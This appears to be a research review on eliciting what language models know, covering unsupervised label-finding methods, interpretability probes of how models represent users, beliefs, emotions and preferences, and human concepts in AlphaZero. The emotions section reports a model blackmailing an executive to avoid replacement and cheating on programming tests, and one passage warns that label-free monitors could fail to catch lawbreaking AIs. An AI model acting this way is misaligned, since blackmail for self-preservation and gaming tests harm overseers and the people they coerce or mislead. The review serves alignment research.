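Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues ran it on Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15% when they ran it on all the questions, as someone who couldn't tell which ones to trust would have to do. Adding unlabelled hard questions therefore made the method worse, although its main advantage was supposed to be that it needs no labels.

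These results show that a model can keep representing the truth while it says something else, which elicitation requires. They are less informative about human simulators, because Alice and Bob disagree on many of the training questions, so the labels already rule out Bob's answers. In the vault that guards the diamond, the truth and human opinion agree on every case that people can label, so the labels can't rule out human opinion.

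### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues proposed a more demanding test than contrast-consistent search: a model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that meets this test and then trains the model on them. For a set D of examples x with labels y, the score is:

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

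P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to a label when the prompt contains the other labelled examples. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same sum. The weight α is usually 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposing claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, or honesty is more harmless than lying; and hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. To avoid contradictions, the model must mark exactly one claim in each pair as true, which it can do in four ways. Two of these mark honesty and hacking, or lying and correct code, as more harmless. No familiar concept fits either combination, so the model has trouble predicting one label from the others. Marking honesty and correct code as more harmless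 makes each label easy to predict. Marking lying and hacking as more harmless would also form a pattern, but that pattern conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

If the model gives each of the four labels a probability of 0.9, the first part of the score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. If each has a probability of 0.5, it is about −139. A contradiction lowers the score by only a point or two, so the method removes contradictions in a separate step. This step is needed because giving every example the same label also makes the labels easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues switched off the check for contradictions on one task, the method almost always gave every example the same label.

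There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The search starts with eight random labels and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the rest of the set.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score has risen. If it has fallen by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T).

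T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start, but only about 2% after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search avoid getting stuck, and the search can correct labels later. Even when the researchers made all eight starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1, a family of openly available models from Meta. The tasks were to recognise correct answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (the TruthfulQA dataset), recognise correct solutions to school maths problems, and judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on labels from different sources and of probes from contrast-consistent search.

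| Task | Coherence maximization | Dataset's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Helpfulness | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

In the first two tasks, the dataset's labels are correct. For helpfulness, each label is one person's judgement, while the test measures agreement with a majority of four people. The model therefore predicted the majority better without labels than after training on individual judgements. In the OpenAI experiments, by contrast, students recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which replies people prefer. The new result suggests that pretrained models represent people's preferences between replies in a fairly salient form, although 68% accuracy is not very high.

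Wen and colleagues found these results suspiciously good. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them separately reproduced the findings with different code. They also compared the model's labels with equally accurate labels that had random errors. The model's labels worked much better in prompts, perhaps because their errors fitted the model's understanding of the task.

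Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had more trouble when they ran the published code on the helpfulness task in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. They also found that the check for contradictions on TruthfulQA leaked information. It required all answers with the same correct label to receive the same label, so a model that recognised one false answer could get several others right without knowing anything about them. Removing the check lowered accuracy only moderately in the original experiments, so the leak probably doesn't account for most of the result.

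Shrivastava and colleagues used a much simpler method. They asked the model for answers, used these as examples in the next prompt, repeated this and removed contradictions. Training on the resulting labels recovered 91–99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. Even examples with random labels helped a lot, presumably because they showed the model what kind of task it was doing. The concepts in these benchmarks are so salient that almost any reasonable method elicits them. Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 raised accuracy by about 10 points with correct labels, but by less or not at all with the label-free methods.

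### Human traits, private tastes and a chatbot

The most direct evidence that models represent something about people beyond human ability comes from the task of telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. People got about 60% right and the model about 80%. With only 100 test pairs, the human figure could easily be off by about five points, but not by twenty. On the 48 pairs meant as examples for the model, the five annotators were right only 53.8% of the time, and a model prompted with their labels could not use its full ability.

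Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% on this task just by asking the model, and about 78% with correct labels in the prompt. This casts doubt on how much coherence maximization contributed, but it strengthens the evidence that the model had information about the writers, because asking was almost enough to elicit it. A writer's gender helps predict the next words, so it makes sense for a language model to represent it. This task doesn't test whether models represent the mistakes people make when they judge someone else's work.

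On the poem task, the method did no better than chance because it had no information that poems mentioning the sun counted as better. This shows that a supervisor with an unusual preference must still communicate it, by describing it or providing labels.

Eliciting a model's concept of helpfulness seems to take very little description. Wen and colleagues gave the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 5,000 pairs of replies, each with the claim that one reply was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. They used a faster version of their method, which trains a model on part of the data and has it relabel the rest. They then trained a reward model on the resulting labels and used it to score a chatbot's replies as the chatbot learned from 250,000 attempts at maths, coding and other instructions. They trained a second chatbot in the same way, but its reward model was trained on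 the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products.

On average, the two chatbots did about equally well. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. However, the scores came from a reward model that Anthropic uses in production, which was presumably trained on human ratings. High scores therefore mean only that the replies were of a kind people rate highly.

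### When something else is more salient

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats methods like this one as a search for the set of answers that are most probable together under the pretrained model. It proves that such a search improves a model when the model's prior approximates the process that generates correct answers well. But a model pretrained on human writing may approximate what people say more closely than what is true. Where the two differ, the most coherent set of answers could be the one people would give.

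Canavan and colleagues looked for cases where coherence would mislead a model. They gave Llama 3.1 pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a feature to one of them at random. They used repeated prompting as a simpler substitute for coherence maximization, and also tested direct questions, contrast-consistent search, PCA and several new combinations.

Accuracy fell most when the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers, with most methods losing more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting a solution in the past or future tense lowered it by less than 2. A method for finding what a model has worked out for itself should not depend on what a professor said. Following the professor isn't entirely unreasonable, though, because in ordinary writing a professor's answer to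 a school maths problem is probably right.

They also used texts in which a method could pick up either of two real features. On the PolitiFact statements, methods tended to pick up political leaning instead of factual correctness. Among the label-free and partly labelled methods, only ensembles of PCA probes avoided this. For comments from news sites, the prompt asked which were sexually explicit, but every method except repeated prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

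The ensembles are a version of Burns's idea of listing the candidates. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 directions in the activations into one score. They weighted each direction either by whether it agreed with the rest or by how well it identified the larger of two numbers, an easy task with correct labels. In their online summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they report that the PCA ensembles did not solve the problem with the news comments.

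Training a probe directly on the easy task worked well in one case, detecting malicious sequences of computer commands when 99% or all of the available training examples were safe. On the larger Llama model, a probe trained only to compare numbers scored 0.87, measured by how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. No other method exceeded 0.75. This suggests that the model has a representation of truth general enough to cover both arithmetic and computer security. On the smaller model, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67, and on the PolitiFact statements it followed political leaning, as most other methods did.

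The last test mixed maths problems with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would have been confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. Most methods were about equally confident about both, and repeated prompting marked all the liberal answers as correct, treating one group's opinion as fact. None of the methods did reliably well on any of the three kinds of challenge: competing features, unbalanced examples and questions without a correct answer.

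### Truth and what people believe

Most of these experiments cannot distinguish "true" from "what well-informed people believe", because researchers need questions with known answers to measure accuracy. A method that found what an expert would say would do as well on school maths as one that found the truth. High accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, shows that a method did not simply pick out the popular belief. But the method could still have found what well-informed people believe, because people have corrected these misconceptions in writing and a model can learn from those corrections.

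The blog posts are a better test, since people were often wrong about them. A search that found what people would guess should have been right about 60% of the time, not 80%. But the annotators' poor results suggest that people have no strong shared belief about who wrote a given post, so there was little shared opinion for the search to find. The pairs that people got wrong would be more informative than the overall score. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to people's, it should be right on about 80% of those pairs too. A much lower figure would mean that it shares some of their stereotypes.

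When an opinion conflicts with the truth, a label-free method often finds the opinion, as it did with Alice and the professor. In those cases the opinion was in the prompt, so a probe might have picked it up by matching words. The liberal answers were not in the prompt as anyone's stated view, so they are better evidence that a label-free method can mistake a belief for a fact. However, questions of political opinion have no correct answer that the method could have found instead.

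An error that everyone makes would be harder to deal with. If nobody has ever noticed a flaw in computer code, no text corrects it, and a set of labels could repeat the mistake every time and still be consistent. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge, since some salient and consistent human beliefs may be wrong. Canavan and colleagues give an example of how such a failure could go unnoticed. If people used a label-free method to catch AIs that break the law in ways humans would miss, they would have no correct labels to check it against, and might not discover that it had failed until the consequences were catastrophic.

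## Interpretability studies of how language models represent people

Interpretability researchers usually start from a specific fact about a person, such as a user's age or a character's mistaken belief. They test whether a probe can predict this fact from the model's activations, and whether changing how the activations represent it changes the model's behaviour. A search without labels instead finds whatever is most salient in the model, which may have nothing to do with people.

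### A worked case: four traits of the user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. The study is a good example of how the method works because it covers the whole process, from raw data to changed behaviour.

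The researchers first needed conversations with users whose traits they knew. Few such conversations exist, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900, with instructions such as "This human user is a male". To check the results, they had GPT-4 guess the users' traits from the conversations. Its guesses matched the instructions 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status.

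Next, they added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or another trait) after the user's last message and recorded the activations at the final word, which are 5,120 numbers in each layer. They trained a linear probe for each group, such as children or older adults, to separate that group from everyone else.

The probes for age were trained on 3,200 of 4,000 conversations. A probe with 5,120 weights can fit almost any labels for that many conversations, even random ones, so only its accuracy on the other 800 is very informative. The probe at the best layer was 98% accurate on those. Accuracy generally rose from earlier to later layers, so the probes were probably detecting something the model had computed and not just the words of the conversation.

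Finally, Chen and colleagues steered the model. While it wrote its answer, they added 8v to the activations in ten of the middle and later layers, where v is a probe's direction for, say, "female". For each trait they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered in opposite directions, and GPT-4 had to match the two answers to the two kinds of user, which guessing would get right about half the time.

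They trained a second set of probes on activations from the end of the user's message, without the added words. The table compares the two sets.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy, added words | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading accuracy, user's message | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success, added words | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, user's message | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

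The second set was worse at reading every trait but better at steering it. The direction that makes a trait easiest to read is therefore not always the one that most influences the model's answers. Chen and colleagues think the second set steered better because the model was preparing at that point to answer many different requests, not just one question about the user.

Some effects of steering were surprising. The model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it responded that there were no direct flights.

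Nineteen people talked to the chatbot while a dashboard showed the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings matched people's real age, gender and education 78% of the time. Over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man, and the dashboard showed that it had classified him as a woman. Although the reading was wrong about his gender, it matched how the model was treating him, as a probe of the model's internal representation should.

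### Users in ordinary conversations

The fall from over 90% to 78% raises the question of whether probes trained on artificial conversations find the same thing that models use in real ones. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested this on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit clue about the user. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' F1 score, which is 1 when there are no misses or false alarms, was 0.99 on similar prompts and 0.43 on natural conversations. The drop was nearly the same for the other two models.

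Holmov and colleagues then tried a different method. They had a model read a real conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 traits such as income, mood and intent. They treated its answers as its beliefs about the user, whether or not they were correct. They also took a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, and trained two linear maps, A and B, to pass the beliefs across:

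v = A · h

h′ = h* + B · v

Here h is the activations of the model that read the conversation, v is a summary of only 128 numbers, and h* is the activations of the copy. Training adjusts A and B until the copy gives the same answers as the original. The summary must then contain what the model inferred about the user, in a form the model can use.

Steering with these summaries flipped 78% of Llama's answers about the chosen trait, compared with 21% for steering the ordinary activations and 13% for a random change of the same size. However, it also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve traits. Outside the multiple-choice questions, steering changed a film recommendation and the hero of a story, and changing the user's apparent intent affected how often Llama refused harmful requests.

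The three models also arranged users in similar ways. Holmov and colleagues rotated one model's summaries to fit another's, then transferred the first model's belief about a user in cases where the two models disagreed. The second model adopted that belief in 53–54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this similarity, but it could also arise because the models learned from much the same kind of text.

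A user's expertise matters more for supervision than their gender or income, because estimating how much a rater knows would help a model predict which flaws the rater will miss. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models represent an estimate of the user's expertise and that steering this estimate changes the reading level of their answers. Irrelevant details such as the user's socioeconomic status shifted the estimate more than they shifted the answers, so someone who looked only at the answers would underestimate how much the models were stereotyping.

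### What a character believes and what is true

The important question for human simulators is whether a model represents what a person believes separately from what is true. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tested this with short stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other.

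The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and labelled whether it was true and whether Noor believed it. When Noor misses the swap, the two labels differ, so the researchers can use these stories to separate truth from belief.

Researchers trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the parts of the network that move information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether a statement about a story was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether a character believed the statement, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right over 80% of the time on stories outside the training set.

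They then steered Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B, and asked both models what the characters believed. The table shows accuracy on the false-belief versions, where the character misses the change, and the share of stories where the model got both versions right.

| Direction of steering | Mistral, false belief | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, false belief | DeepSeek, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
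| None | 33% | 31% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 33% | 32% | 49% | 40% |
| "The character believes it" | 30% | 29% | 50% | 42% |
| "It is false" | 49% | 41% | 46% | 44% |
| "The character believes it and it is false" | 66% | 58% | 74% | 38% |

The direction for the character's belief had almost no effect in Mistral, although probes could read that belief. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a much stronger representation of the truth outweighed it. The direction that combined belief and falsehood nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral got right in both versions.

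In DeepSeek, the combined direction did just as well on the false-belief versions, but accuracy on the true-belief versions fell from 73% to 63%, and the model got both versions right less often than with a random direction. Steering seems mainly to have biased it toward one kind of answer.

These were weak models even in 2024, when GPT-4 got both versions right for 97% of the stories without steering. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such models' internal representation of the true state of affairs is fairly stable, but their representation of another person's belief changes with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording should not matter.

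Truth was therefore more salient than human belief in these models, which is the opposite of what imitation saliency would require. But the stories state the truth, while the model has to infer what Noor believes. In the vault and diamond example, the person's belief is easier to infer because it follows from the video, while the truth may depend on physics that nobody understands. The type of test material also matters in simpler ways. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) studied a model that takes video as input and found that many attention heads captured what a character in a simple grid world believed.

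### How a model works out a belief

A probe shows that information is present but not how the model arrived at it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct works out what characters in a story believe. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model should answer "coffee".

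Prakash and colleagues propose that the model first marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. At the word "coffee", it stores the markers for Carla, her container and the drink together. To answer the question, it uses the markers for Carla and her container to retrieve the marker "second drink", which it then uses to retrieve the word "coffee". They call each retrieval a lookback.

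They tested this by copying the activations at the last position of a second story's prompt into the same position in the first. In the second story, Carla acts first and uses tea, so the correct answer there is "tea". When they copied the activations after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then the activations contained the word itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer".

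"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories, but it is the expected answer if the copied activations contained only the marker for "first drink", because the first drink in the original story was beer. General disruption of the model would be very unlikely to produce this particular mistake, so the result is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy.

Some stories also say that one character can see the other. The model then uses another lookback to retrieve information about the character being watched. In a story where Bob cannot see Carla, copying in activations from a sentence that says he can made the model answer as if he had seen her.

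Each experiment used 80 short stories with two characters, and the model had correctly answered questions about all of them. The model may not need to store what a character believes until someone asks about it, so a probe could fail to find a belief that the model can work out. The same could be true of a human simulator, in which case a search of the activations might find only the information the model uses to work out the supervisor's opinion, and not the opinion itself.

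Language models may track false beliefs using mechanisms that are not specific to people. Psychologists have long compared false beliefs with false photographs, which show a scene that has since changed. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found a group of attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track any mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, including false photographs. They leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs. This may not matter much for alignment, because a model that can work out what an outdated picture shows has most of what it needs to predict what someone who trusts the picture will say.

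### What Aristotle would say

A model can also speak as someone who holds false beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They compared false statements the character would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves".

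Researchers trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers written in each character's voice. The model took on the character almost every time, but the scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When someone challenged those beliefs, the model defended them only 14.2% of the time. Prompting the model to play a character also changed the truth scores very little.

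More thorough character training raised the scores by 0.124, and the model then defended the false beliefs 62.3% of the time. How much a role changes a model's representation of the truth therefore depends on how developers train the model.

Scores fell less for falsehoods that the character would have accepted than for those the character would have rejected. This happened for all 15 characters, both with prompts and after training on the 300 answers, so the activations also contain some information about the character's opinion.

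The false beliefs had an average score of 0.43 after training, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the score of 0 for ordinary false statements. The probe may respond partly to whether people have ever believed a statement. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it could be tracking something close to truth, such as how likely the statement is to appear in text.

This study is close to the experiment needed to test imitation saliency. But people have since corrected Aristotle's mistakes in writing, as they have the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so the result provides little evidence about mistakes people still make. The study also used only open models, so repeating it on a frontier model would be useful.

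### Preferences and values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what models prefer. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a number to each outcome, its utility, so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the average utility is 1 for x and 0 for y, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

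This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models almost never had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's activations for that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

A language model's own preferences can be very different from what people want. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A probe that reads this ranking accurately has detected the model's preferences, not a representation of human values.

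The same study had Llama 3.3 70B predict the preferences of more than 30 politicians and parties, to see where the models stood politically. A better test could build on this. As Zhu and colleagues did with truth and belief, researchers could label each outcome twice, with the model's own choice and with the choice it predicts for a particular person. They could then see which label is easier to read from the activations, and which direction changes the model's choices when they steer along it. If people's preferences were as easy to read as the model's own, that would support the hope that a weak signal is enough to elicit them.

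### Emotions

The most detailed study of a frontier model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), which looked for representations of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion and averaged its activations over each set. They then subtracted the average over all emotions to get a vector for each one. They also removed the directions in which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text, since these might be unrelated to emotion.

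The researchers then checked that the vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When they raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector reflected the danger of the situation rather than the user's stated feelings.

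The model represents the emotions of whoever is speaking separately from those of the other speaker, using vectors that were nearly at right angles to each other. The results were similar whether the speakers were a user and an AI assistant or two people with no particular role, so the model seems to use the same representations for itself as for anyone else.

To test whether the vectors influence behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between activities in pairs drawn from a set of 64, then ranked the activities by Elo score, the system used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.71). The researchers then steered the model with a vector while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points,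 and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, vectors that correlated more positively with the model's preferences also tended to raise scores more when used for steering (a correlation of 0.85).

Steering also changed more serious behaviour. In one test, an AI assistant learns from company emails that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Weak steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and equally weak steering towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

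Representations that a model learned in order to predict people can therefore affect how the model itself behaves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* raised the similar possibility that a reporter would reuse the predictor's model of people. The emotion vectors make it more plausible that a model would reuse its knowledge of a supervisor's mistakes, but they do not show that it does.

### Probes that learn the wrong thing

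*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) gives an extreme example of probes that detected the wrong property. The probes distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but only because the questions for each kind had a different format. Causal tests found no link between the pattern the probes detected and how the model reasoned.

One standard check is a control task, in which researchers assign the inputs random labels that have nothing to do with the model and train the same kind of probe on them. If the probe does nearly as well as it does on the real labels, it is learning the task itself instead of reading something the model has computed. This check detects probes that are too powerful, but it would not detect the problem with the formats, because the format was present in the activations. To rule out that problem, researchers have to vary the format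 and the reasoning separately, as Zhu and colleagues did with truth and belief.

Another check is to probe the input before the model has processed it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined a claim that models can monitor conflicts among their own beliefs. Probes given only the initial representations of the names, without context, did as well as the model or better. Earlier researchers had also changed the model's predictions by steering, which shows that a pattern has an effect but can leave its meaning in doubt. Their result fits equally well with a model that simply computes something from the names.

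Tests on held-out data can mislead too if the data comes from the same source as the training data. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect emotions that a character feels but may not express. The probe chose among 15 emotions and was right 71–83% of the time in four of five kinds of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the dialogues, and did not use it as evidence that the model keeps a lasting record of each character's emotions.

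### How far causal tests help

Steering can push activations into states that never occur naturally, and the behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the concept. In Qwen3-8B, random directions flipped 27% of the answers about users. Even a direction that works can have side effects. In Llama, steering changed 37% of the answers about other traits.

The measure of success can also be misleading. In the blackmail test, very strong steering towards anger made blackmail less common, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead. Judged only by its blackmail rate, the model would have seemed to be behaving better.

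Researchers who combine probes with causal tests have good replies to some of these objections. They can compare their results with those from random directions of the same size, which shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Holmov and colleagues kept the summary of the user the same and changed only where they inserted it. In Llama, the location found by training worked better than a random one in 85 of 86 tests, though in Qwen it did so in only 62. Sofroniew and colleagues left half of the activities alone as a comparison. Prakash and colleagues have the best reply, because they predicted a specific wrong answer and the model gave it.

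These tests can show that a model uses a representation on a particular task, but not that it would use the representation when learning from a supervisor's labels. The fear of imitation and the hope for elicitation are both about what the model uses when it learns from those labels.

### From people in general to a supervisor's mistakes

None of these studies looked for a representation of the errors that a particular supervisor makes. Representing a reviewer as a tired 40-year-old with a degree is not enough to predict that he will overlook a flaw in the timing of two operations. A model's default representation of a user may also be inaccurate for a particular person. Holmov and colleagues found that their models represented the average user as a middle-income European man, though the models' confidence in this was not very high.

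A representation of a typical person could still cause trouble, because a model does not need information about an individual reviewer to predict the mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

Researchers could test this directly with the reviewers who mark code. They would collect programs with known flaws, record which flaws the reviewers noticed, and train one probe to predict whether a program has a flaw and another to predict whether a reviewer would notice it. They would then test both probes on kinds of flaws that neither was trained on. If the second probe did much better than the first, and steering the model along the second probe's direction changed its verdicts, that would be good evidence for imitation saliency in that model.

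All of these models first learned from human writing, which is easier to predict with representations of what people know, want and feel. Later training does not seem to erase these representations. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors responded similarly in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. But Sonnet 4.5 had learned to predict people before it had any reinforcement learning. Representing people would be less useful to a model that got most of its abilities from trial and error in simulated environments. The chess programs whose concepts researchers have probed never had to predict people, and some learned only by playing against themselves.

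## Comparisons of human and machine representations as ability grows

Some superhuman chess programs were trained without human games, so any human concepts inside them cannot have come from copying people. The best studied is Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its network takes a position, estimates who will win, and assigns a probability to each possible move. A search program uses both outputs to look ahead.

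### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. The team, which included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, scored positions from 100,000 recorded human games for a long list of concepts. Some concepts came from the hand-written evaluation rules of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. The team programmed another 116, including forks and pins. They then trained linear probes to predict the scores from AlphaZero's activations at every layer and at many stages of training.

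For concepts with a numerical score, they measured success by

r² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error from always guessing the average)

A probe's r² is 0 if it is useless and 1 if it is perfect. For Stockfish's overall score for a position, r² was very low until about 16,000 training steps, but by 64,000 steps it was above 0.75 after ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers. Many concepts were also easier to read from the activations than from the raw description of the board, so the network's processing had made them more accessible.

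One of these concepts was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. AlphaZero therefore represents something about what its opponent could do, though it only ever had to predict its own play. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning from the piece counts alone, the weights settled near the conventional piece values that beginners learn after AlphaZero had trained for 128,000 steps.

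Probes could hardly predict some human concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. They could predict others, such as Stockfish's score for threats, in early layers but less well in later ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. In a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, probes read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. That may be too strong, because a linear probe also fails when a network keeps the information in a more complicated form, or when it has used the information and no longer needs it.

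AlphaZero reached these concepts by a different route from people. Nearly all of the earliest recorded human games open by moving the king's pawn two squares forward, and players broadened their choices over five centuries. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 opening moves the same probability and then narrowed its choices. The moves it came to prefer also depended partly on chance. McGrath and colleagues compared how four training runs played the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening. Two runs settled on the Berlin defence, which human experts long considered slightly inferior, and the other two on the traditional reply.

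The study is good evidence for the modest version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, since material and threats matter to anyone who wants to win at chess. But people chose the concepts in advance, so a high score shows that AlphaZero's activations contain a particular human concept, or something that closely tracks it, and doesn't measure how much else they contain.

### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

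To find some of the rest, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without saying in advance what they were. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with a line that its search had considered and rejected. A concept, in their method, is a direction v in the activations that is stronger along the chosen line at every step:

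v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines. Many directions satisfy the inequality, so the researchers took the one with the smallest total weight, which usually uses few activations. They reversed the inequality for plans meant to prevent something.

Most directions found this way are useless or familiar. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also required that patterns from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than patterns from human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

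The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters answered 25% of the puzzles correctly before the lesson and 47% after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The experiment was very small, and no grandmaster took the second test without the lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from learning to expect strange moves. The "correct" answer was also simply the move AlphaZero chose.

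In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had picked. The advanced pawn weakened the opponent's king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. Players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they didn't think to combine them here. Schut and colleagues suspect that people have fixed habits about which concepts apply to which positions.

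A human rater scoring these moves one at a time would probably have judged the bishop's detour a waste of time. So even if a superhuman model shares all its raters' concepts, it can still combine them in ways the raters would mark down.

### Predicting human moves takes human games

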